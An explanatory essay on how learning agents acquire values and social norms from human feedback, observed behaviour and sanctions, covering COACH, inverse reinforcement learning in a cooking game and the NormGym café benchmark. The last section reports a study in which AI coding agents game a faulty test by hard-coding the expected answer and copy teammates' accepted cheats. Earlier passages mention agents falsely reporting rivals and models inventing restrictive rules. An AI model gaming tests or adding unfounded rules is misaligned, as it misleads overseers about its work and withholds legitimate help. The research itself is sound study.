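TAMER works best if a trainer has a fixed opinion of each action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people do in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, a mediocre dog avoided them but took a long route, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

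Each dog behaved in one of these ways for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the long way round, and the researchers compared people's feedback on its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| What the dog had done before | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green (bad) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Taken the long way round (middling) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the shortest route (good) | −10.8 | −18 |

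The same step tended to earn praise from people who had seen the dog do worse, and criticism from everyone else. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback estimates an action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than the learner's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from state s onward.

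Suppose the expected return is 2 for walking through the green, 5 for the long way round and 8 for the shortest route. If a dog always walks through the green, taking the long way has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3, so it deserves praise. The advantage of the long way is 5 − 8 = −3 if the dog always takes the shortest route, and 5 − 5 = 0 if it already always takes the long way.

The last of these predictions doesn't fit the experiment's results very well. People who had watched the dog take the long way twice should have been indifferent when it did so again, but they gave it −18.3. They may have been losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving, or comparing it with the route they wanted. The experiment is good evidence that people take a learner's past behaviour into account, but weaker evidence that their feedback measures its advantage.

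MacGlashan and colleagues used this idea to build COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), a learning method that adjusts the agent's policy in response to feedback without predicting the feedback. Positive feedback makes the agent more likely to repeat what it has just done, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Stronger feedback has more effect, and without feedback the policy stays the same.

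### Why faint praise can make a learner forget

As a learner improves, it usually takes the right action, so that action's advantage shrinks towards zero. A trainer who responds to advantage will praise the action less and less, as the owners of the improving virtual dogs did.

Suppose a TAMER agent predicts feedback of 4 for staying still and 2 for moving forward. The trainer wants it to stay still but is now nearly satisfied, and gives only 1 each time it does so. If the agent corrects half of the error each time, this happens:

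| Praise for staying still | TAMER's new prediction for staying still | What TAMER does next | Effect of the same praise on COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | Stays still | Becomes more likely to stay still |
| 1 | 1.75 | Moves forward | Becomes more likely to stay still |

TAMER treats the fainter praise as a lower rating, until moving forward looks better than the praised action. Silence would have done no harm, because TAMER ignores it. A trainer who stops giving feedback may therefore do less damage than one who keeps saying "good" with less enthusiasm.

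MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. A trainer used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a pink ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. To teach it to stay still, the trainer gave many rewards in quick succession. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward for staying, and it moved forward.

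The trainer also tried to teach the robot five behaviours with each method, using a games controller that could send feedback of +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, the robot learned all five, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three simple ones, such as following the ball, but tended to forget earlier lessons, so the trainer had to repeat them. It failed to learn the other two, which built on earlier lessons. In one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a large reward for the whole sequence. After this training with COACH, the robot went to the cylinder even without the ball.

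The trainer was one of the paper's authors, who presumably knew what kind of feedback suited COACH. The paper gives no success rates over repeated trials and doesn't report a long test without feedback. In principle the behaviour would last indefinitely, because COACH's policy changes only when there is feedback. But the robot would only be keeping a habit, so if somebody put a chair between it and the cylinder, nothing in COACH would make it look for another way round.

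*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) combined COACH with a neural network. People could then use 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback to train an agent in the video game Minecraft to act on raw screen images. The agent stored past feedback and trained on it repeatedly to learn more from each response.

Reusing old feedback is hard to reconcile with COACH's premise that feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour. If an owner praised a dog for taking the long way round when it used to walk through the green, that praise is out of date once the dog knows the shortest route, and replaying it would push the dog back towards the long way. Arumugam and colleagues' method adjusts for changes in how likely the agent is to take an action, but not for changes in how its trainer would judge that action.

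The original COACH also has a more basic flaw in that it leaves out the discount factor, so it can settle on a policy that gives too much weight to distant rewards. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* and propose a corrected version. They prove that it converges, though not always to the best policy, with three kinds of trainer: one who rewards immediate results, one who marks each action right or wrong, and one who judges actions by their advantage. The proofs assume that a trainer sticks to one of these styles, but the harsh response to the dog that kept taking the long way suggests that real trainers may not.

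### What happens when the trainer leaves after 30 episodes

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, designed an agent for trainers who leave before it has finished learning. For each action, the agent estimates both the expected return from the environment, Q, and the trainer's feedback, H. It then chooses the action with the highest combined score:

α_q × Q + α_h × H

Both weights start at 1, but the weight on the trainer's feedback, α_h, shrinks by 0.01% at every step. It falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and 0.007 after 50,000. The agent therefore follows its trainer at first and gradually comes to rely on the environment.

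In one test, the agent had to find its way through a maze. The environment gave it a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtracted 0.01 for every step. A simulated trainer gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 when it didn't. Like a real person, the trainer sometimes responded late or not at all, and after 30 episodes it stopped giving feedback.

DQN-TAMER kept improving after the feedback ended because it could still learn from reaching the goal. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER that receives no environmental reward, stalled. The same pattern appeared in a game where the agent drove a taxi to pick up a passenger. Stalling is a milder failure than the one in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid, where the ordinary learner collapsed as it kept learning after the rewards had stopped.

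Arakawa and colleagues also had a person train a small robot car to get through a real maze just by watching it. A camera recorded the person's face, and a neural network classified the expression. A happy face counted as +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The network got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned well.

Random errors like these average out, but consistent ones don't. If someone frowned with concentration whenever the car approached a difficult corner, the car would learn to avoid that corner.

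In the maze and taxi tests, the trainer's feedback and the environment's rewards favoured the same goal, so the agent lost little by gradually giving the feedback less weight. But if a trainer teaches a delivery robot to slow down near children while the environment rewards only fast delivery, the robot will start to speed past children again as the weight on the feedback shrinks.

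## Game agents that learn altruism by observing people

Cobot, Sophie and the robot car could learn only from people who responded to their actions. Children also learn a lot by watching people who aren't trying to teach them. In a University of Washington announcement (2025), the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff describes values learned this way as more "caught" than "taught".

Oliveira, Li, Meltzoff and colleagues (2025) tested in *Culturally-attuned AI* whether software can also pick up values from people. They recorded two groups playing a cooking game, in which one group shared more than the other, and trained a separate agent on each group's play. The agents received no praise or correction, so they had to infer what the players found rewarding from the players' actions.

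### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most under a given reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that explains given behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000 to model how humans and animals learn and to provide reward functions for machines.

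A simpler approach is to copy the actions themselves. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares the two approaches using an expert's routes through a city. A program that has only copied the expert's turns may get lost when a road is closed, but one that has worked out that she prefers, say, quiet streets can plan another quiet route.

The trouble is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose a player could put her onions in her own pot, but always leaves them on a bridge for another chef to collect. At least four reward functions would explain this:

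| Possible reward function | What she would do if the other chef could no longer reach the bridge |
|---|---|
| 1 for an onion in her pot, 2 when the other chef gets one | Cook |
| 10 for an onion in her pot, 20 when the other chef gets one | Cook |
| 1 for an onion in her pot, 2 for an onion on the bridge | Keep putting onions on the bridge |
| 0 for everything | Anything |

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes all these problems. A constant reward makes every behaviour equally good, rescaling the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best, and very different reward functions can favour the same actions. An observer also can't tell whether a learner is receiving the shaping rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell derived, because they don't change the best policy.

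Watching the player for longer won't settle what they care about. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this is harmless if they all lead to the same outcome where the learner will use them. In the example, whether the player cares about the other chef or about onions on bridges makes no difference until somebody blocks the bridge.

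It therefore helps to watch people in different surroundings, but Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents on a single kitchen. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that a learned reward will transfer to new environments, even if its exact form remains uncertain, as long as actions have sufficiently different effects in the environments the learner has seen.

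### Two unequal kitchens

The game is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs work side by side in separate kitchens. A chef earns 10 points by putting three onions in a pot, fetching a bowl and delivering the soup. The left chef's onions are close to the stove, while the right chef has to walk much further for them. The left chef can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time, and a round lasts only 60 seconds.

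The participants were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played the first round on the left, not knowing that the chef on the right was a bot. The bot called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues had expected Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist, meaning that they give more weight to the group's welfare. But the measure also depends on how well people cook. A player who shares one onion scores 0.5 if they deliver two soups, but only 0.2 if they deliver five.

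For the second round, participants moved to the right-hand kitchen. Half had a neighbour who left onions on the bridge for them, and the other half had one who never shared. When they returned to the left-hand kitchen for a third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had in the first round. The others showed no significant change, even though they had just experienced the same disadvantage.

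Participants may have been returning the generous neighbour's favour, or they may have been following its example, as children did with the adult models who changed their moral judgments. Either way, one minute of the neighbour's generosity changed people's sharing by at least as large a proportion as the initial difference between the two groups, which was statistically significant only in the first round.

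### How the agents learned

The researchers trained the agents on the first round only. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces, each beginning when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. Players shared the onion in 476 of these traces, or 16%.

Eighteen numbers describe each moment in a trace:

- Six give the player's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove.
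- Four give the direction the player is facing.
- Four show whether the player is carrying an onion along the shortest path to the stove, and how far along it.
- Four show whether there is an onion on the bridge, in the pot, in the player's hands or in the other chef's hands.

A small neural network takes these numbers and produces a reward. Its weights start out untrained, and the program improves them by repeating the following steps:

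1. It trains an agent to earn as much as possible under the network's current rewards.
2. It calculates how often this agent would visit each state.
3. It compares this with how often the human players visited the same state.
4. It adjusts the network to give more reward for states the players visited more often than the agent, and less for states they visited less often.

For example, if players left an onion on the bridge in 16% of traces and the agent did so in 5%, the adjustment would increase the reward for an onion on the bridge.

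This method, called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people usually choose the more rewarding path but sometimes don't. In its simplest form, the probability of a path is proportional to e^(total reward). If cooking and sharing were the only paths, players who shared 16% of the time would have a total reward about 1.65 higher for cooking than for sharing. A reward of zero for everything would no longer fit, because players would then share half the time. Some of the ambiguity remains, because totals of 1.65 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.65 and 100.

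The choice of features also limits what the network can learn, because the 18 numbers don't include the call for help, the scores or how far the other chef has to walk. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards may implicitly capture fairness. But every player in the training data had a disadvantaged neighbour, so someone who helps only disadvantaged players would look the same as someone who gives onions to anybody.

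### Rewards in the original kitchen and in new ones

The network learned to reward both agents most for putting onions in their own pot, which is how players earn points. Relative to that, it gave the agent trained on Latino players about three times as much reward for the two features connected with sharing:

| Feature | Reward learned from White players | Reward learned from Latino players |
|---|---|---|
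| Onions in own pot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion on the bridge | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Other chef has an onion | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The bottom row is hard to interpret because a trace ends as soon as the player puts the onion down. If the other chef is holding an onion during a trace, it can't be the one the player is about to share.

The researchers compared the agents using a *sharing ratio*, the average reward per step on the way to sharing an onion divided by the average reward per step on the way to cooking it. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports ratios of 0.45 for the agent trained on White players and 0.65 for the one trained on Latino players. An agent trained on examples without sharing had a ratio of 0.43, and one trained only on sharing had 0.78.

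On that scale, the "White" agent is about 6% of the way from never sharing to always sharing, and the "Latino" agent is 63% of the way. This gap is far bigger than 0.14 and 0.24 onions per soup would suggest. The training may have exaggerated a modest difference, or the ratio may be a poor measure of it. Even the agent that had seen only sharing has a ratio below 1, as if cooking were more rewarding. The ratio can rank the agents, but it doesn't show how often each one would share.

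Oliveira and colleagues then tested the learned rewards in six altered kitchens without further training:

| Altered kitchen | Steps needed to share, compared with cooking | Ratio for "White" agent | Ratio for "Latino" agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Fewer | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Fewer | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | More | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 5 | About the same | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 6 | More | 0.40 | 0.81 |

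The "Latino" agent had the higher ratio every time, which is good evidence that the difference doesn't depend on one floor plan. But its highest ratio came in a kitchen where sharing takes longer than cooking. This may be because the ratio uses the average reward per step, so a long detour doesn't necessarily lower it.

### From onions to money

In a harder test, the agent has to decide whether to give money to a poorer agent. It starts with 5 units and the poorer agent with 2. At every step, each loses 1 unit with probability 0.8 or 2 units with probability 0.2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the poorer agent gets only 2. At each of the 100 steps, the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit.

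The agent earns a reward of 1 when it has money and a smaller reward when the other agent does. As with onions, the smaller reward is 0.27 for the "Latino" agent and 0.08 for the "White" one. The agent also gets a penalty of 1 whenever its balance reaches zero, so each step without money leaves it 2 worse off. Suppose a donation would give the other agent money for one more step but might leave the donor with none for a step. The "Latino" agent should donate if the risk of running out is below 0.27 / 2, or 13.5%, and the "White" agent only if it is below 4%.

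The "Latino" agent did donate more often over 100 episodes. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The results held when the researchers doubled the episode length or changed how likely the expenses were.

This shows that a reward learned in one task can produce sensible behaviour in another, but the researchers did the hardest part of the transfer themselves. They matched "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". Given this match, it is unsurprising that the agent with the larger reward for the other's wealth gave more away. A different match, such as treating a donation like an onion on the bridge, would have used rewards of 0.38 and 0.12 instead. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made the match by hand and that this can introduce bias.

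The agents learned their donation policies from these rewards over 100,000 practice episodes, without seeing any human donate. Like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner, they generate their own reward once people are no longer present.

### Coming to want what other people want

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what somebody else wants. Oliveira and colleagues then made that estimate the agent's own reward function. A child who works out that her neighbours enjoy giving things away has no designer to make their wants her own, so she could understand their generosity without becoming generous.

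In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) try to explain how culture changes what people want for its own sake. Someone who copies a celebrity's haircut may have come to like the haircut itself, or may only believe that it will make people admire him. Their theory is about the first kind of change. In it, people start with inborn rewards, such as food and social contact, and acquire others in two ways.

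*Conditioned reinforcement* makes something rewarding by pairing it with an existing reward. In one experiment, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. Researchers then made the sugar water unpleasant by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, so they apparently wanted the cue itself and not just the drink.

*Imitative incentive learning* happens when a person infers what somebody else is pursuing and starts to want it too. In one experiment, children aged three to five at first performed no better when they received a plastic disc for correct answers. They then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children did to get them. Afterwards, receiving discs improved their own performance. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the children had come to value the discs, though the children might also have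 assumed that the discs must be good for something because others were getting them.

A society influences how people learn values, both from reward and punishment and from imitation. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that a medieval serf who was punished for defying his lord could come to value obedience in itself, and that he was more likely to imitate other serfs than nobles because nobles seemed too different from him. When conditions change, new rewards and punishments lead people towards new values, but imitating the majority slows the change. This could explain why a community keeps a taboo long after it has stopped benefiting anyone.

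The theory describes the step from recognizing a value to adopting it, which Oliveira and colleagues' designers performed by hand. It also implies that people learn selectively, whereas the game agents learned from a group's average. But the historical examples only illustrate the theory, and Rigoli (2026) acknowledges in *On the origin of the reward function* that few experiments have separated imitative incentive learning from other explanations.

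Rigoli also considers how people get from particular habits to a general value. A person who has come to like attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to his parents might infer that he values respecting tradition, and then pursue that in new situations. This is the same kind of generalization as the one from onions to money. Rigoli calls the idea speculative and says research has yet to show whether something as abstract as "being generous" can become rewarding through conditioned reinforcement.

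### Averages and individuals

An agent trained on a group's average behaviour may be wrong about most of its members. Sharing in the first round varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, both larger than the group averages. If sharing followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White one only about 61% of the time. In the earlier version of the paper, ethnicity, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

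The White group also had a higher proportion of women (78%, compared with 52% of the Latino group), and men shared more than women. Oliveira and colleagues report that this gender effect was twice as large as the overall difference between the ethnic groups. After controlling for gender, age and politics, they still found that Latino participants shared significantly more. But they sorted the agents' training data only by ethnicity, so the "White" agent's behavior may partly reflect the gender imbalance in its data.

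Calling one minute of sharing onions a cultural value is also a stretch. Participants received $2 however many soups they delivered, so they gave up only points by being generous. Oliveira and colleagues accept that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and that real situations rarely offer one obvious way to be kind. They mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when researchers presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. They also propose having Latino and White people play the donation game, and write that the AI is "culturally misaligned" if people's choices don't match the agents'.

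Rajesh Rao, the paper's senior author, told the University of Washington that the approach should scale with a greater amount and variety of data from each culture. More variety would help with the narrowness of the game, but a group's average still would not be a good guide to the person an agent is dealing with.

### What people do and what they endorse

A player who shares nothing may still believe that she should have, since she may have been concentrating on the controls or not realized what the bridge was for. An agent that infers her values from her behaviour will conclude that she cares little about the other chef. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods that improve such inferences by allowing for people's uncertainty and mistakes, but notes that these methods assume people's policies stay fixed. The participants who received help doubled their sharing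 within minutes, so an agent trained on their third round would have inferred different values for the same people.

Oliveira and colleagues chose to observe behaviour instead of asking for moral judgments because they wanted to imitate how children absorb values. They recognize that children also absorb prejudice this way, and that an agent could learn to discriminate from the people it watches. They propose monitoring what the agent learns from and what it does, and filtering out behaviour that is discriminatory or breaks the law or society's principles. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide what the filter should block, and observing people can't settle that if their behaviour is what needs filtering.

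They also argue that people can inspect the learned rewards for problems. This works well for a feature with a clear name, such as "other agent has onion". Inspection would show that an agent places little weight on other people, but not whether the people it learned from would approve of that.

Asking people to compare examples of behaviour could better reveal what they endorse. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that learn a reward function from such comparisons. For example, a player who kept all her onions could watch recordings of her own round and of someone else's who shared, and say that the other person played the way people should.

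## Newcomers learning a group's rules from sanctions

An agent that only watches people can see what they do, but not what they object to. Sanctions reveal some of those objections. A new care home worker may not know that the residents mind who changes the television channel until she sees them glare at a colleague for doing it. She can learn the rule without anybody correcting her.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can learn a group's rules from sanctions when they join and nobody has explained the rules.

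### A hidden rule in a café

The newcomer enters a simulated café, drawn as a grid, where five to nine other agents walk around in orange, green or blue shirts that mark their social groups. It has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Each goal earns 10 points, each step loses 0.1 and each collision loses 5. Breaking the café's hidden rule loses 20, which cancels the reward for both goals. When an agent breaks the rule, a red cross appears next to it for one step, where everyone can see it.

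Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary rules, so that models couldn't rely on manners learned from their training data. For example, one rule lets agents move only on even-numbered turns, and another makes them queue in a zigzag. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, and writes down its best guess as it goes. One of the other agents breaks the rule and the rest follow it, so the newcomer has some sanctions to watch.

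The researchers then fix the newcomer's final guess and test it in six new episodes, three in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. In every episode, the shortest route to the newcomer's goals breaks the rule. An episode counts as a *joint success* only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the rule.

For example, one rule is that nobody may leave by the bottom door. In the test, the newcomer has to sit at the bottom right and then leave by any door. If it hasn't learned the rule, it will use the bottom door because that is the closest.

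Nine of the 50 rules concern doors. Three make everyone use the same door, three forbid one door, and three give each social group a door of its own. Suppose a newcomer somehow knew that the rule was one of these nine, and then watched four agents leave:

| What the newcomer sees | Door rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| A green agent leaves by the left door, and no cross appears | Everyone uses the left door; bottom door forbidden; right door forbidden; orange uses right, green left and blue bottom |
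| An orange agent leaves by the bottom door and gets a cross | Everyone uses the left door; bottom door forbidden; orange uses right, green left and blue bottom |
| An orange agent leaves by the right door, and no cross appears | Bottom door forbidden; orange uses right, green left and blue bottom |
| A blue agent leaves by the right door, and no cross appears | Bottom door forbidden |

The three uneventful departures eliminate seven of the nine possible rules, while the sanction eliminates only one, so a newcomer that attends only to red crosses would miss most of the evidence. But the real newcomer doesn't have a list of possible rules or know that this one is about doors, and it can at least learn from a cross where to look.

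### Following a rule and finding it out

The best models did fairly well, but much worse than a model that already knew the rule:

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new building | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
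| Best human for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learner trained from scratch | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its joint success when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, or about four people per rule, and Li and colleagues counted only the best person on each. The human figure therefore shows that people can learn the rules, but not how well a typical person would do.

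Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well in buildings it had never seen. It kept what it had learned as a sentence, such as "don't leave by the bottom door", which is as easy to apply in a library as in a café. The reinforcement learner had no such sentence. The researchers trained a separate network for each rule over a million steps, counting a sanction as a reward of −20. Without penalties for sanctions and collisions, this learner reached 98.3% of its goals in the café. With them, it spent more than half of its steps waiting, and in a fifth of its test episodes it waited the entire time.

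Standing still makes some sense for a learner that can't tell which moves break the rule. If it reaches both goals but breaks the rule twice, it loses 20 points overall, before counting its steps, while standing still for 100 steps loses only 10. It had learned that moving was dangerous instead of learning the rule.

The test instructions also told the language models to behave in line with the rule they had learned. In Grusec and Goodnow's terms, the test therefore shows whether a newcomer perceives the group's message, but not whether the newcomer would accept it if left to decide.

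### Learning from one's own mistakes

Li and colleagues found that the models' guesses about the rule improved most after a model had broken the rule itself, less after it had seen another agent do so, and hardly at all after other agents had followed the rule. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must stay away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that would have earned a sanction if this were true, but none did. The model kept this guess until one of its own moves got a red cross. Human participants, by contrast, mostly said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

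Part of this difference may come from how the models received the evidence. Their written memory recorded their own sanctions, including up to five older ones. Another agent's sanction appeared only as a red cross in the current image, so a model that didn't mention it in its reasoning would have no record of it a step later. The memory listed where the other agents had been over the previous ten steps, but not that their moves had gone unpunished. Recording every agent's sanctions in the same way would test more fairly whether models can learn from other agents' mistakes.

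Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the rule and receiving sanctions of their own. They also believed in rules that didn't exist. According to an AI judge, 43% of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses had no basis in the café's real rule. In one episode, it correctly inferred that the queue bent to the left, but also that agents had to leave by a particular route and keep out of certain areas. Watching other agents walk through those areas without a sanction should have corrected the mistake. The scoring didn't penalize such extra rules as long as the newcomer still reached its goals, but they would make a care robot less useful if it refused to enter half the common room.

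The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to use social evidence better, using 33 of the rules for training and the other 17 for testing. The most successful training combined two exercises, in which the model saw a record of what had happened so far and either chose a permitted move or judged whether another agent's move would break the rule. On the 17 test rules, its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 56.9% at choosing moves and from 53.4% to 83.6% at judging them.

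Little of this carried over to the full task. The model's joint success in the café rose from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes), but it still barely changed its guesses after watching others. Each exercise required a single answer, while a newcomer has to form a theory, notice what contradicts it and revise it over 200 steps. Larger models might benefit more, since this one couldn't complete any episodes before training.

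Sanctions in this café are always correct, so even a newcomer with a perfect score would still need to learn how to handle false ones. In simulations of competing AI agents, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that some agents falsely report their rivals for breaking the rules.

### Agents that learn what to punish

Members of a group also help enforce its rules, which the newcomers in the café can't do. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that societies punish violations differently, so people presumably have to learn how to punish them too.

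In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn both to follow and to enforce rules. In one of their games, the agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field they cover, so everyone does better if the whole group plants the same colour. But half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant.

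Agents can zap one another with a beam. The first zap freezes the victim for a while, and a second soon afterwards temporarily removes the victim and gives it a reward of −10. Nobody tells the agents which behavior to zap, so the group has to develop its own rules.

Each agent has an extra network that predicts whether the group would zap someone in a given situation. It learns from every zap, including those the agent didn't see, and from every occasion when an agent could have zapped a neighbour but didn't. This means it also learns from behaviour that goes unpunished, which the language models in the café largely failed to do. The agent gets a small extra reward for zapping when the network predicts that the group would, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it predicts that the group wouldn't.

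This magnified whatever pattern of zapping happened to appear early. If a few agents zapped others for planting green berries, more agents learned to do the same, and planting green stopped being worthwhile. Groups with the extra network were more likely to settle on one colour than groups without it. They also earned more in total, even after subtracting the penalties from zaps. But some groups settled on blue, which none of their members preferred.

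In a second game, where agents had to clean up pollution, Vinitsky and colleagues tested what happened if the extra network never stopped learning. The group's earnings rose early on and then fell sharply. The researchers weren't sure why, but one of their explanations is that once every agent avoids the forbidden act, the network gets no more examples of it and may forget that the group disapproves, so agents may start doing it again. They prevented the decline by freezing the network after a set amount of training.

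Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner rewards itself for doing what its caregiver wanted, but the berry planters reward themselves only for punishing others correctly. They follow the rule to avoid being zapped. If a planter moved to a field where nobody zapped anyone, it would still get an internal reward for punishing others who planted the wrong colour, but none for planting the right colour itself.

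Rules that are useless in themselves can help such agents learn. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had agents forage in another simulated world, where some of the berries were poisonous (*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*). The poison took effect only later, so the agents had trouble connecting the illness with the berry. A taboo on poisonous berries helped, because other agents punished anyone who ate them.

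The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and to comply, and the group did better in the middle stages of learning. A later version of the work, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, concludes that pointless rules can teach agents how to enforce and comply with norms in general. This may be because a second taboo gives them more practice, and enforcing a rule about harmless berries takes the same skills as enforcing one about poisonous berries. The benefit appeared in agents that learned everything from scratch, so it may not extend to models that already know a lot about rules.

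### Is a sanction a punishment or a piece of news?

In both berry worlds, a sanction changes behaviour by lowering the reward of the agent that receives it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* rejects this account and treats sanctions as information rather than rewards. For example, if you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister doesn't hear it and suffers nothing, but your friend now has a slightly different idea of how prime ministers should behave.

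This resembles the view that praise is communication from a teacher, except that a sanction communicates to everyone who sees or hears about it. In the theory, people choose actions much as a language model continues a text, by working out what someone like them would do in their situation. Sanctions they have witnessed inform that judgment. At first a sanction influences them only when they remember it, but with enough repetition the rule becomes automatic.

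The two views therefore differ on what should weaken a rule. A simple reward learner starts to unlearn a rule when it breaks the rule and nothing bad happens. According to the theory, people's behaviour depends on precedent, so a rule should weaken when they see others break it without being sanctioned, even if they have never broken it themselves.

The theory also predicts that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing sanctions. In the café, language models, which the theory uses as its model of the human mind, learned little from other agents' sanctions. This is weak evidence against the theory because the people in the theory remember everything they observe, while the models in the café had a written record of only their own sanctions. A stronger test would give the models a record of everything they observe.

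A harder problem is that the theory can explain almost any response to incentives. Under the theory, rewards and punishments do affect behaviour, but somebody who seeks rewards is also completing a pattern, because they have learned that people with such a goal act this way. Simply showing that people avoid punishment therefore can't count against the theory.

Researchers could get better evidence by varying the penalty in a sanction separately from the information it carries. In the café, they could keep the red crosses but remove the 20-point penalty, or take away the points without showing a cross. If only the crosses matter, the newcomer should follow the rule just as well when breaking it loses no points. *Punish and Voice* describes an experiment of this kind with people, who played a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Some could punish each other, some could send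 messages, and some could do both. Punishment increased cooperation when it came with a message about the norm. The paper's model of these players includes both the norm and self-interest, which seems more plausible than either alone.

Another test would use a newcomer that the group can't punish. A simple reward learner learns nothing from watching another agent be punished, but a more sophisticated one may reason that it could be next. If the newcomer knows it is immune and still follows the rule after seeing others sanctioned, it can't be doing so to avoid punishment.

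The existing café results can't settle the matter. The language models' weights stayed fixed, so a sanction could influence the models only as information. But their instructions included the 20-point penalty, so they may have used that information to protect their score.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Other agents' behaviour had a much stronger effect in a different study. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. For example, a program might have to add two numbers, but a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. Correct code fails this test, and an honest agent can submit it anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbid adding a line that returns 5 whenever the inputs are 2 and 2, which would be reward hacking.

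Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams and could open a file containing their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check had labelled each teammate's code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

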